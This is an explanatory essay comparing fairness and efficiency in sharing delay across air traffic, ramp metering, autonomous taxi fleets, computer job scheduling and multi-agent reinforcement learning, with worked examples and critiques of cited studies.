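Compared with ration by schedule, the plan with the least total delay saved one airline nothing in May and two airlines nothing in July. Max-min fairness gave all four airlines the same saving, but reduced the total saving by 8.5% in May and 5.6% in July. The theoretical maximum reduction is 36%. The effect on total delay was smaller, because optimisation could remove only about a tenth of the 46,821 minutes of delay that ration by schedule produced in May. Equal savings added 360 minutes to the minimum delay that month, an increase of 0.8%, or about five seconds per flight.

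Most of the improvement for the worst-off airline came from the first step away from the optimum. With α at 0.5, an airline that would have saved nothing in May saved 802.5 minutes, 83% of the most that the program could guarantee to every airline, and the total saving fell by only 5%. Bertsimas and colleagues' own data therefore suggest that even a weak preference for fairness can be worthwhile, although they had concluded from their worst-case limits that a manager who would set α below 0.5 might as well ignore fairness.

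Counting passengers' delay instead of flights' delay raised the price of fairness. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so giving them a landing slot saved more passenger-minutes. The price of proportional fairness was then 23% in May and 21% in July, and the price of max-min fairness was 31% and 27%. Equal savings left passengers with 3.8% more delay than the optimum in May and 3.0% more in July.

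This is good evidence that fairness between a few similar airlines adds little delay. It is weaker evidence about a large carrier and a small one at the same airport, because their possible savings would differ much more. Two days are also a small sample, although Bertsimas and colleagues consider them representative.

### Small flows and crowded sectors

Minimising average delay can unintentionally put small groups at a disadvantage. *Quantifying the Tradeoff Between Fairness and Delay in Traffic Flow Management* (Roy and Wan, 2009) models air traffic as several queues that share a limited capacity. Flights join each queue at random, and all take the same time to serve. When the capacity is divided to minimise average delay, flights in minor flows wait much longer than flights in major ones.

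In a simplified example, 16 flights an hour arrive from the east and four from the west, and the allocator has six landings an hour to spare beyond these 20. When a queue is busy, its average wait in minutes is roughly 30 divided by its spare landings per hour. An extra landing per hour shortens four times as many waits in the eastern queue as in the western one, so the optimum gives the eastern queue more of the spare capacity.

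| Spare landings, east and west | Average wait in the east | Average wait in the west | Total minutes of waiting per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 7.5 | 15 | 180 |
| 3.5 and 2.5 | 8.6 | 12 | 185 |
| 3 and 3 | 10 | 10 | 200 |

Equal waits raise the total delay 11% above the optimum. Moving half a landing to the west raises it only 3% and removes more than half of the gap between waits. Any smooth total changes very little near its minimum, so the first steps towards fairness add the least delay. Roy and Wan likewise found that a moderate increase in cost can sometimes make an allocation much fairer. On the two roads, moving five of the ten diverted drivers back to the short road adds only 15 minutes to the total, although moving the other five adds another 45. The caps on unequal routes in Berlin and elsewhere also kept most of the optimum's saving.

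A study of French airspace seems at first to show a harsher conflict. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (Im, Delahaye and colleagues, 2025) used a month of real flights through the 28 sectors around Brest. It set each sector's capacity at ten aircraft at once and let a separate decision-maker for each sector delay departures by up to 30 minutes, in five-minute steps. The decision-makers removed about 99% of the overload when each gave even a tiny weight to overload in other sectors, and 71% when they gave it none.

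These schedules delayed flights by about 14.2 minutes on average, because the decision-makers had no reason to keep delays short once a sector was within its limit. Im and colleagues then searched for the schedule with the least delay among those that didn't increase any sector's overload. The average fell to 2.5 minutes, but the Gini index of average delay across sectors rose from about 0.58 to about 0.75. This index is 0 when all sectors have equal delays and approaches 1 when one sector has all the delay.

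The Gini index could have risen even if every sector's delay fell, because it is half the average gap between two sectors divided by the average delay. If the delays in two sectors fall from 20 and 10 minutes to 4 and 0, the gap shrinks but the index triples, from 0.17 to 0.5. If the average across sectors was close to the average across flights, the average gap between sectors in the Brest study fell from about 17 minutes to about four. The second schedule is less fair if fairness means equal shares of the delay, but someone who cares about how long people wait should prefer it unless a particular sector's delay rose. First come, first served produced 3.7 minutes of delay on average and an index of 0.71, so it was not much more equal.

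### Ramp meters

A *ramp meter* is a traffic light on a motorway slip road that lets cars join a few at a time. It keeps the motorway flowing, which saves time for drivers already on it but delays those waiting to join. The Minneapolis–St. Paul area (the Twin Cities) had so many meters that Minnesota passed a law in 2000 requiring a test of whether they worked. According to *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, the plan was to turn off 430 meters for six weeks. The shutdown began on October 16, and Levinson and Zhang report that it lasted eight weeks.

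In the *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), Cambridge Systematics found that without meters, drivers waited 2.31 minutes less at the ramps, but the freeways carried 9% fewer vehicles and travel times became far less predictable. The firm concluded that the meters saved more time than drivers spent waiting at them.

The ramp meters didn't save time for everyone. *Ramp Meters on Trial*, by Levinson and Zhang, found that they helped long trips much more than short ones. Drivers can make up the wait at the ramp if they stay on the freeway for 15 miles, but not if they leave after two exits. An earlier version of the paper found that metering on Route 169 helped people who travelled more than three exits and hurt those who travelled less. It also found that metering might not shorten trips overall once ramp delays were included, so the total saving is less certain than the official evaluation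 implies.

Drivers seem to have become more accepting of the meters after living without them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% of commuters in 2000 to about 14% in 2001. In March 2002, the state began adjusting some meters automatically based on both ramp queue lengths and freeway conditions, according to the department.

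Researchers have since looked for ways to share the waiting between ramps. A widely used controller called ALINEA measures how crowded the motorway is just past each ramp and lets in more cars if it is below a target, or fewer if it is above. Each ramp acts alone, so some can end up with very long queues. Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026), in *C-EQ-ALINEA*, add one term to the rule:

new inflow = old inflow + K × (target − measured crowding) + K_c × (neighbours' average inflow − own inflow).

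K and K_c set the strength of the two corrections, and the average gives nearer neighbours more weight. A ramp that lets in fewer cars than its neighbours therefore starts letting them in faster, and its neighbours let them in more slowly.

Riehl and colleagues compared the new rule with ALINEA and with METALINE, an older method that coordinates the ramps, in ten runs of a simulation of Amsterdam's 32-kilometre ring road. The table gives average delays in seconds between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. at the 11 ramps with enough traffic to measure. The last column is for the most efficient version of the new rule, in which each ramp considers three neighbours in each direction.

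| Ramp | No meters | ALINEA | METALINE | C-EQ-ALINEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 550 | 260 | 305 | 137 |
| I | 444 | 330 | 325 | 259 |
| B | 402 | 137 | 102 | 89 |
| G | 317 | 233 | 237 | 135 |
| H | 283 | 208 | 204 | 116 |
| E | 274 | 197 | 186 | 154 |
| F | 235 | 180 | 177 | 122 |
| K | 199 | 97 | 117 | 84 |
| D | 189 | 145 | 151 | 112 |
| A | 152 | 135 | 149 | 106 |
| J | 67 | 48 | 90 | 67 |
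| Average | 283 | 179 | 186 | 125 |
| Gini index | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Vehicles that set off | 44,994 | 44,812 | 43,555 | 40,798 |

On these figures, the fairest controller is also the most efficient. Only drivers at ramp J do no better than they would without meters, and they lose 19 seconds compared with ALINEA. The new rule saved 751 hours of delay compared with ALINEA, but about 4,000 fewer vehicles set off, and the delay figures may leave out the time those vehicles spent waiting to enter the simulation. If each of them waited 11 minutes without being counted, the saving would disappear.

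A milder version, in which each ramp considers one neighbour on each side, is more convincing. It let through only 2.4% fewer vehicles than ALINEA, and it reduced the average delay to 157 seconds, the longest to 272 and the Gini index to 0.20. But when Riehl and colleagues weighted the same neighbours by a different measure of distance, the index rose to 0.29, higher than with no meters at all. They also acknowledge that the rule assumes the ramps have enough room for queues, which many real ramps lack.

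### When fairness costs nothing

Sharing delay more fairly need not increase the total when the existing allocation wastes capacity. A motorway without ramp meters wastes capacity, and a better controller can shorten the wait at nearly every ramp while also making the waits more equal. Ration by schedule also leaves some avoidable delay across a national network. Compared with ration by schedule, the max-min plan for the four airlines saved 3,870 minutes of delay in May and made no airline worse off.

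The price of fairness does not show such gains because it compares a fair plan with an optimum that may not be politically possible. Researchers had shown for years that optimisation could cut total delay by nearly 10%, but Bertsimas and colleagues observed that most of these proposals remained unused, ostensibly because some airlines might lose. If airlines would block the optimum but accept the fair plan, they save 3,870 minutes by giving up the further 360 that the optimum could have saved.

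Fairness also adds no delay when several allocations share the lowest total. At a single runway, any order of landing gives the same total delay, so the allocator can choose the fairest one. Drivers who pass through two pairs of roads can swap roads between stages without changing the total, and the drone planners in Toulouse more than halved the number of reversals without raising the cost of delay. Bertsimas and colleagues mention a class of problems, called polymatroids, where every allocation that wastes nothing has the same total. They consider the condition restrictive because it fails when some agents need more of the resource than others for the same benefit.

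Different groups' interests can also be compatible. *Flight and passenger efficiency-fairness trade-off for ATFM delay assignment* found that an allocator could sometimes improve the result for flights or for passengers without worsening it for the other group.

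## Whose delay counts, and compared with what?

An allocator who has decided how much extra delay to accept for fairness still has to decide whose delays to compare and how to measure them. The agents could be flights or the passengers on them, and delay could be measured in minutes or as a share of the trip. Some people compare individuals, while others care more about gaps between groups such as neighbourhoods. An allocation can look fair on one comparison and unfair on another.

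### Flights or passengers

Suppose a plane with 250 passengers and another with 50 reach a runway together, and one of them has to wait ten minutes. An allocator who counts flights has no reason to prefer either order, but one who counts passengers lands the larger plane first, because that causes 500 passenger-minutes of waiting instead of 2,500. If the allocator does this every day, people who fly from small towns will usually be the ones who wait.

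In *Flight and passenger efficiency-fairness trade-off for ATFM delay assignment*, Montlaur and Delgado examined how much the two counts differ at Paris Charles de Gaulle, using the schedule for a busy morning in September 2014. In their model, 285 flights bring 39,820 passengers in six hours, and about a fifth of the passengers have a connection. For two of those hours, the airport can take only 40 landings an hour instead of 80.

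Their measure of flight delay includes each aircraft's late arrival and its late departure on the next flight. They multiply the late departure by 1.8 because it tends to delay later flights as well. Their measure of passenger delay includes the delay to everyone on both flights, plus the time people wait for another plane after missing a connection.

| Aim of the landing order | Flight delay in minutes | Passenger delay in minutes |
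|---|---|---|
| Keep the original order (ration by schedule) | 3,775 | 589,102 |
| Least flight delay | 2,553 | 459,200 |
| Least passenger delay | about 3,900 | 239,594 |

The landing order that minimizes flight delay reduces passenger delay by 22% compared with ration by schedule, while the order that minimizes passenger delay reduces it by 59%. Missed connections explain part of the difference. An aircraft with a long stop in Paris can arrive late without delaying its next departure, but a passenger who misses a connection may wait hours for the next plane.

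Montlaur and Delgado treat ration by schedule as the fair standard and measure unfairness by how far a plan deviates from it. Starting from the best order for flights, they could cut this deviation by 32% while adding less than 4% to flight delay. For passengers, the same reduction added 20% to the delay.

The figure for passengers is hard to interpret because the measure counts both reductions and increases in delay as departures from the standard. At the best order for passengers, the departures add up to 560,868 minutes. Since total passenger delay falls by 349,508 minutes, about 455,000 of those minutes are reductions and only about 106,000 are increases. About four fifths of the supposed unfairness is therefore passengers on some flights waiting less than before. Montlaur and Delgado acknowledge that they are measuring change from current practice, not how evenly passengers share the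 delay. Someone trying to protect passengers from heavy burdens would look only at the 106,000 minutes of increases and who bears them.

### Minutes or slowdown

*Slowdown* is an agent's actual travel time divided by its travel time on an empty network. A ten-minute wait doubles a ten-minute trip, for a slowdown of 2, but adds a sixth to an hour's trip, for a slowdown of 1.17. If two agents have the same origin and destination, the ratio of their slowdowns equals the ratio of their travel times. Among such agents, the highest slowdown divided by the lowest is therefore the unfairness ratio. Slowdown extends that comparison to agents who make different trips.

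If one of these two drivers must wait ten minutes, an allocator who squares whole trip times delays the driver with the shorter trip, while one who wants to keep the highest slowdown low delays the driver with the longer trip.

Slowdown is a reasonable measure if people allow more spare time for longer trips, as many do. But a nurse who arrives ten minutes after the shift starts is just as late whether she lives an hour away or nearby. Equal slowdowns would also give the longest delays to people who live far from work, including those who moved because they couldn't afford to live closer.

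Average slowdown can also give very short trips far more weight than long ones. Suppose half of the hundred drivers finish their trips at the end of the two roads, and the other half drive for another 100 minutes without congestion. On empty roads, the local drivers need 0.6 minutes and the long-distance drivers 100.6. Each car that leaves the short road saves every car still on it 0.6 minutes, which reduces a local driver's slowdown by 1 and a long-distance driver's by only 0.006. An allocator who minimised average slowdown would therefore send all fifty long-distance drivers down the 108-minute road. Total time on the two roads would be 6,900 minutes, compared with 6,000 if everyone took the short road.

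### Trip lengths and neighbourhoods

The average for a whole fleet can hide a group that regularly does badly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, looked for such groups by simulating fleets of self-driving taxis on street maps of Manhattan (4,594 junctions), Chicago (18,702) and San Francisco (10,147). They drew the trips from each city's official taxi records. At every step, a taxi either moves along one stretch of road or waits because there is no room ahead. The main tests use one taxi per junction, and all the taxis set off at once.

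A program called a *coordinator* chooses the taxis' routes, decides which taxi moves first, or does both. Hu and colleagues compared six existing coordinators. The simplest sends every taxi along its shortest path. Another computes a user equilibrium, but it was too slow to finish in Chicago or San Francisco at this level of demand. PIBT settles conflicts by priority, GLC combines shortest paths with local rules for giving way, and FAIR-RD gives priority to taxis that are running late.

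To compare trips of different lengths, they sorted the trips into ten equal groups by empty-road time and calculated each group's mean slowdown. To compare neighbourhoods, they first subtracted each length group's mean slowdown from the slowdown of every trip in that group, so that a neighbourhood wouldn't look unfairly treated just because it had many short trips. They then averaged the results for each taxi zone. *Spatial inequity* is the standard deviation of these zone averages, and they calculated it both by where trips start and by where they end.

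No trip length did worst everywhere. With shortest-path routing, long trips tended to have the highest slowdown in all three cities. With PIBT and GLC, long trips still had a higher slowdown than the shortest ones in Manhattan, but the shortest trips did worst in Chicago and also did badly in San Francisco. Hu and colleagues attribute these reversals to two opposing effects, since the same wait causes a larger slowdown on a short trip, but a longer trip passes more places where the taxi may have to wait. The street network and the coordinator determine which effect is stronger, so always protecting short trips would, in some cities, help passengers who were not the worst off.

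Gaps between neighbourhoods grew as Hu and colleagues added taxis, and were larger when trips were grouped by origin than by destination. With GLC in Manhattan, spatial inequity was 1.01 by origin and 0.49 by destination. Hu and colleagues attribute the growth to congestion but don't test why origins matter more. One likely reason is that many taxi trips start in a few busy districts, where cars that set off together queue for the same streets, but have spread out by the time they near their destinations. More taxis lengthen the queues in busy districts, while those in quiet districts can still leave freely. If this is right, the simultaneous start exaggerates the gap. The measure also contributes to the growth. If congestion doubled every trip's slowdown, spatial inequity would double too, even though the ratios between districts' slowdowns stayed the same.

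### Rerouting the taxis that have waited longest

Hu and colleagues then designed a method called SPARE to reduce these gaps without replanning every route at every step:

1. Each taxi starts on its shortest path. The program counts how long each taxi has waited and how much waiting has happened at each junction.
2. At regular intervals, the program halves the junction counts, so that old congestion matters less than new.
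3. It selects a limited number of taxis, starting with those that have waited longest in total.
4. It gives each of them the cheapest route to its destination, where the cost of a stretch of road is one step plus the count at the junction it leads to.
5. GLC decides which taxis can move, and the counting continues.

Suppose a taxi's direct route has four stretches of road and passes one junction with a count of 6, for a total of 10. A seven-stretch detour past junctions with counts of 0 totals 7, so the taxi takes the detour. Hu and colleagues prove that the program selects the taxis with the most accumulated waiting and finds the routes with the lowest totals on current counts. They don't prove that the new routes will be faster, since other taxis may crowd onto them.

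The last three columns of the table show the standard deviation of mean slowdown across trip lengths, spatial inequity by origin, and spatial inequity by destination.

| City | Coordinator | Mean slowdown | Between trip lengths | By origin | By destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | FAIR-RD | 4.56 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| | GLC | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| | SPARE | 2.84 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
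| Chicago | FAIR-RD | 20.51 | 7.86 | 5.05 | 3.83 |
| | GLC | 17.31 | 5.67 | 4.54 | 2.42 |
| | SPARE | 17.09 | 5.67 | 4.16 | 2.35 |
| San Francisco | FAIR-RD | 5.68 | 2.66 | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| | GLC | 4.60 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| | SPARE | 4.51 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.81 |

In Manhattan, SPARE reduced total travel time by 21% compared with GLC and nearly halved the gap between origins. In the other two cities, it reduced total time by less than 2%. In Chicago, PIBT produced a smaller gap between origins (3.83) than SPARE did, but its trips were slower on average. The Chicago results are of little use for judging ordinary traffic, because the mean slowdown of 17 would make a ten-minute ride take nearly three hours.

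FAIR-RD, which gives priority to whoever is running latest, did worse than GLC on every measure in every city. Long trips have more time to fall behind, so the rule probably lets them go ahead of short trips, where each extra wait causes a larger slowdown. Prioritizing by minutes of delay seems to have made slowdown less equal here.

Prioritizing the most delayed taxis also contributed little to SPARE's success in Manhattan. When Hu and colleagues selected delayed taxis at random, mean slowdown rose only from 2.84 to 2.85. When they kept the selection rule but ignored congestion in choosing new routes, mean slowdown rose to 3.43, almost as high as with no rerouting. So in Manhattan, sending some cars around the worst jams made the system both faster and more equal. Selection mattered more in Chicago, where rerouting random taxis raised mean slowdown to 19.18, higher than with no rerouting.

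Two groups can have the same average delay even when individuals wait for different lengths of time. *Class Treatment in Queueing Systems* (Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak, 2008) describes a queue in which customers arrive in pairs, one of each type. Suppose each customer needs a minute of service, and the server takes each type first in half of the pairs. Both types then wait half a minute on average, but in every pair one customer waits a minute and the other doesn't wait at all.

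Low inequality between individuals, in turn, can hide a badly treated minority. Suppose each member of a group making up 1% of customers loses ten minutes, while everyone else gains six seconds. The standard deviation across all customers is only about one minute. Raz and colleagues prove that when overall unfairness is low, only small groups can do much worse than average.

### How inequality indices can mislead

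Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which three agents can divide a benefit in two ways, and common measures of inequality favour the division that most people would think worse.

| | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0.5, 0.5, 0.87 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.727 |
| Total | 1.87 | 1.727 |
| Worst-off agent's benefit | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 0.37 | 0.277 |
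| Standard deviation | 0.174 | 0.115 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.132 | 0.107 |

The second division has a lower total and leaves the worst-off agent with less. Yet it is more equal by all three measures in the table and by four others that Bertsimas and colleagues list, including the Theil and Jain indices. This is mainly because the best-off agent loses 0.143. Measures of spread improve when the best-off agent loses, even if nobody else gains.

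The indices can also conflict. The table below compares the system optimum for the two roads when the long road takes 60 minutes with the optimum when it takes 108 minutes.

| | Long road takes 60 minutes | Long road takes 108 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who lose compared with equilibrium | none | ten, by 48 minutes each |
| Gap between longest and shortest trip | 30 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Standard deviation | 15 minutes | 16.2 minutes |
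| Standard deviation divided by the mean | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Unfairness ratio | 2 | 2 |

The Gini coefficient is twice as high for the optimum that makes nobody worse off. The coefficient depends on how many pairs of drivers have different travel times, and there are 2,500 such pairs when fifty drivers take each road but only 900 when ten take the long one. Like average unfairness, it can therefore be lower when a few people bear a heavy burden.

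Bertsimas and colleagues avoid the problem by judging fairness by the worst-off agent's benefit. Of the measures they considered, it was the only one that was easy to interpret and always ranked the max-min fair allocation first. But it doesn't reflect how everyone else fares, so it can't replace the other measures entirely. An index is most informative when reported with the average and worst delays. In Manhattan, for example, the Gini coefficient of slowdown was 0.365 with GLC and 0.275 with SPARE. Mean slowdown also fell, so SPARE can't have made trips more equal just by slowing down the least delayed ones.

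### The longest wait or the shortest job

In a queue, one agent may claim the right to go first because it has waited longest, and another because it needs the least time. For example, a job that needs ten minutes may reach a computer just before a job that needs one minute.

| Rule | Short job finishes after | Long job finishes after | Total minutes | Short job's slowdown | Long job's slowdown |
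|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 11 minutes | 10 minutes | 21 | 11 | 1 |
| Shortest first | 1 minute | 11 minutes | 12 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Equal sharing | 2 minutes | 11 minutes | 13 | 2 | 1.1 |

Serving the short job first makes the long job finish one minute later and the short job ten minutes earlier. Equal sharing, which computer scientists call *processor sharing*, gives every job present the same fraction of the computer's capacity at each moment.

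Raz and colleagues use equal sharing as their standard of fairness. For a single server that is never idle while a job is present, they in effect measure how far each job departs from it by

D = s − ∫ dt / N(t),

where s is the service the job receives and N(t) is the number of jobs present at time t. The integral runs from the job's arrival to its departure and gives the service it was due. Under first come, first served, the two jobs are together for ten minutes and each is due five. The long job gets all ten, so D is 5 for the long job and −5 for the short one. If the short job goes first, the figures are −0.5 and 0.5.

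This measure also gives weight to arrival order. If two jobs need two minutes each and arrive a minute apart, finishing the earlier one first leaves each job half a minute from its due share. Switching to the later one as soon as it arrives leaves each job one minute away.

Raz and colleagues prove that any rule that ignores job length and never interrupts a job favours long jobs. A job gets at least its equal share while the server is working on it, and a long job keeps the server for longer. First come, first served is such a rule, so it favours long jobs. But in their numerical examples, giving priority to short jobs was fairer than first come, first served in many cases but not all. In *Scheduling for Today's Computer Systems*, Wierman (2007) treats fairness between jobs of different sizes and fairness in the order of service as separate properties, which makes it easier to see when a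 rule improves one at the expense of the other.

### Do large jobs suffer?

The best-known rule of this kind, *shortest remaining processing time*, serves the job with the least work left and interrupts it if a shorter one arrives. Gong and Williamson (2005), in *Revisiting Unfairness in Web Server Scheduling*, explain that on a single server this gives the lowest possible average time from arrival to completion. The main objection is that a steady stream of small jobs could leave a large one waiting indefinitely.

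Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001), in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, compared SRPT with equal sharing and found the unfairness "surprisingly small". They concentrated on workloads in which a few very large jobs make up much of the work, a pattern common in computing. Suppose other jobs take up 80% of a server's time. Under either rule, a very large job then gets only about a fifth of the server and takes about five times as long as it would alone, because nearly all the smaller jobs that arrive during its stay finish before it does. Jobs somewhat below the largest size can do worse under SRPT than under equal sharing. A large job would do much better under first come, first served, where it would wait only for jobs that arrived before it.

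Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues, in *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, tested the idea on a real web server, with five other machines requesting files. They sorted requests into six priority classes by how much data remained to be sent. When the server's connection was busy, this reduced the average response time by a factor of three to eight compared with equal sharing. Only the largest request became slower on average, by a factor of 1.2. The benefit was smaller over long-distance connections, and fell to 25% in a test where the network lost a tenth of the data packets. This seems worthwhile for a website, since most people who occasionally request a large file also request many small ones.

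A job can also do badly because it arrives at a busy moment. Gong and Williamson separate this unfairness from unfairness that depends on a job's size. They inserted one test job at a random point in a record of a million requests to the 1998 World Cup website, and repeated the simulation about 3,000 times for each job size. Averages by size alone would miss the effect of timing. In the standard model, equal sharing gives jobs of every size the same expected slowdown, but a job that arrives at a busy moment can still take far longer than another of the same size.

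With several servers, always choosing the shortest jobs is not even the most efficient rule. *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (2025) describes a policy that provably has a lower average response time, because it sometimes puts large jobs first to keep more servers busy. Suppose two servers have three jobs, two that take one minute and one that takes two. If the two short jobs go first, the long one then runs alone and finishes after three minutes. If the long job and one short job go first, all three are done after two minutes. The finishing times add up to five minutes either way, but the second plan has both servers free a minute sooner for later jobs.

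### What more data could settle

Some of these disputes depend on facts that researchers could find out. Montlaur and Delgado had to estimate how many passengers were changing planes because air traffic managers lack full records of connections, which airlines could supply. Researchers could rerun the taxi simulations with realistic departure times to see whether the gap between origins remains. They could also find out who starts trips in the badly served districts. Hu and colleagues had no demographic data and warn that past taxi records may reflect bias in where taxis were available. Surveys could test whether a ten-minute delay matters less to people on a long trip than on a short one, which would help a utilitarian choose between measuring delay in minutes and measuring slowdown.

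Evidence about how people judge queues would also help. Raz and colleagues cite psychology experiments as showing that fairness in a queue matters to people, perhaps as much as the wait itself. This finding doesn't establish which order people consider fair. A shopper with a full trolley may let someone with one item go first, but object when a fifth person asks. An experimenter could vary how often people are overtaken and whether they know the reason. If most people didn't mind giving way to short jobs once they understood why, shops and clinics could serve short jobs first with less resentment. Users of a web server can't see the order in which requests are served, so they can only object to the delay.

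Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Someone who thinks arriving first creates a claim may want to respect it even when the people behind need much less time. Two allocators could know exactly how long each landing order would delay every passenger and still disagree about whether people from small towns should regularly wait for fuller planes.

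## What happens when agents choose and learn for themselves?

Most fairness rules need somebody to carry them out. The optimum for the two roads lasts only as long as somebody holds the ten diverted drivers to it, whereas the user equilibrium needs no enforcement and gives everyone the same travel time. But agents reach that equilibrium only once they know how long each route takes. Some learn this sooner than others, and they have to learn again whenever a new road opens, so people who want equal travel times may still need an allocator.

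### Fast and slow learners

Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated commuters who learn by trial and error. Each commuter keeps an estimate of how long every route takes and corrects it after a trip:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (actual time − old estimate).

The full formula also has a term for later trips. Commuters usually take the route that looks quickest. Sometimes they pick one at random, but less often as time goes on.

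Suppose two commuters usually take a route that takes 55 minutes. A new route takes 40, but both expect it to take 60. One has a learning rate of 1/3 and the other 1/15. After one try, the fast learner expects the new route to take 53.3 minutes and switches. The slow learner expects 58.7 and goes back to the old route. The slow learner needs five tries before the new route looks quicker, and until then takes it only by chance. Both commuters have the same roads and rules, so an equilibrium calculation would show no difference between them.

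Michailidis and colleagues measure fairness by *source disparity*, the difference in average travel time between groups that start from different places. They measure efficiency by the *price of learning*, the expected total time at a given moment divided by the optimal total.

The paper's first network adapts Braess's example to two groups of 100 travellers with different origins and the same destination. At equilibrium, adding a link raises total travel time from 300 to 400, or from 1.5 to 2 units per traveller. The disparity is zero before and after. The latency functions printed in the paper give different totals, but 300 and 400 match the standard Braess network with 200 travellers.

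With the link open, groups that learned at the same rate settled at a total between 300 and 400, and the disparity fluctuated around zero. When the rates differed, the slower group still had longer trips at the end of the simulation. The gap was widest when one group learned five times as fast as the other, yet the price of learning was about the same as with equal rates. Michailidis and colleagues conclude that faster learners benefit from new routes at the expense of slower ones. But the link makes the average trip longer on this network, so the faster group may be losing less than the slower one rather than benefiting.

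The second network is a simplified Amsterdam metro. A hundred commuters start in the west of the city and a hundred in the south-east (labelled East), and all travel to Central Station. The cost of a trip is its scheduled time, increased for crowding. The table shows the costs at equilibrium, with group averages calculated from the published totals and disparities.

| Network | Total cost | Average for West | Average for East |
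|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line opened in 2018 | 9,700 | 62.0 | 35.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 43.6 | 29.9 |
| With a possible further link from West to Amstel station | 6,648 | 35.5 | 31.0 |

The North–South line helps both groups, but it helps West more. The further link would make West commuters another 8.1 units better off but East commuters 1.1 units worse off, because it brings some traffic back to the busy stretch between Amstel and Central. It would therefore reduce both the total and the disparity, but it would not be a Pareto improvement.

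Learning commuters didn't always reach these equilibria. With the North–South line, West ended up with longer trips than the equilibrium predicts whenever East learned faster. With the further link, some combinations of learning rates kept the total above the optimum until the simulation ended after 10,000 rounds. Even in the simpler networks, very unequal rates kept the total above the optimum for thousands of rounds. If each round is one trip, a commuter who makes 500 trips a year would take four years to complete 2,000 rounds, so a temporary disadvantage could last for years.

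Michailidis and colleagues treat learning rates as a sign of wealth, citing research that richer people explore more and tolerate more risk. But they gave every commuter the same rate of exploration and varied only how strongly each reacted to a trip. A high learning rate can also make someone abandon a good route after one bad morning. The simulations therefore show that differences in adaptation can create inequality that no equilibrium predicts, but are weaker evidence about rich and poor commuters. Real-time travel information, one of the remedies Michailidis and colleagues suggest, should help whether or not learning rates reflect wealth, because commuters who can look up travel times don't have to learn them from experience.

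### What learning programs are rewarded for

Computer programs can also learn this way. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several programs act in a shared setting and adjust their behaviour to increase their *return*, the total reward they collect over time. Designers can reward each agent for its own return, for the sum of all returns, or for a fair function of them. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists three such functions: the smallest return, a sum that gives lower returns more weight, and the product of all returns.

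Suppose two agents share one job for 100 steps. Whoever holds the job earns 1 per step, and handing it over takes a step in which nobody earns anything.

| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 keeps the job | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One handover halfway | 50 | 49 | 99 | 2,450 | 49 |
| A handover after every step worked | 25 | 25 | 50 | 625 | 25 |

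An agent rewarded for its own return never gives up the job. Rewarding both agents for the sum of their returns doesn't help, because a handover would lower the sum by 1, so agent 2 waits for all 100 steps. The product of the returns and the smallest return are both highest with a single handover.

A designer can't get this result by scoring fairness separately at each step. In each step, one agent earns 1 and the other earns nothing, whoever holds the job, so the score is always the same. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the fairness of expected returns depends on the whole course of events and can't be split into rewards for single steps. It recommends applying the fair function to expected returns instead of averaging the fairness of the actual results. If a coin toss decides which of the two agents keeps the job for all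 100 steps, each has an expected return of 50. The product of these returns, 2,500, is higher than for any plan in the table, even though one agent always ends up with nothing. The recommendation therefore suits agents who will meet many times, but not agents who share a job once.

Early work applied these ideas to traffic lights. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), waits at an eight-lane junction averaged 420.72 simulated time steps under a controller trained to minimise the average wait. Under one trained on a rank-weighted objective, they averaged 427.05, only 1.5% more, and were spread much more evenly across lanes. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also found more balanced waits at traffic lights, but in a data centre the fair controllers achieved lower average bandwidth. Other researchers changed the rewards of individual agents.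 *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes an older method, *inequity aversion*, which reduces an agent's reward when others earn more or less than it does.

More recent methods build alpha-fairness into training. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) divide each agent's possible gains by that agent's expected return raised to the power α. This gives the usual alpha-fair weighting between agents, updated as their returns change during training. The agents then adjust their behaviour one at a time, in random order and by small amounts.

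Xu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the process, no round of adjustments lowers the fair score, and the process approaches Nash equilibria, in which no agent can raise that score by changing alone. Such an equilibrium can still be unfair. For example, if agent 1 never releases the job and agent 2 never tries to take it, neither can raise the score unless the other also changes.

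In two simulated games about shared resources, higher values of α generally led to more equal returns. An earlier method without the theoretical guarantee did about as well in one game and seemed better in the other. Training became unstable when α was above 1, because nearly all the weight fell on the worst-off agent, and an agent that failed to learn disrupted everyone's training. The method also requires positive rewards, so a designer applying it to delay would have to choose a baseline, and that choice affects proportional fairness.

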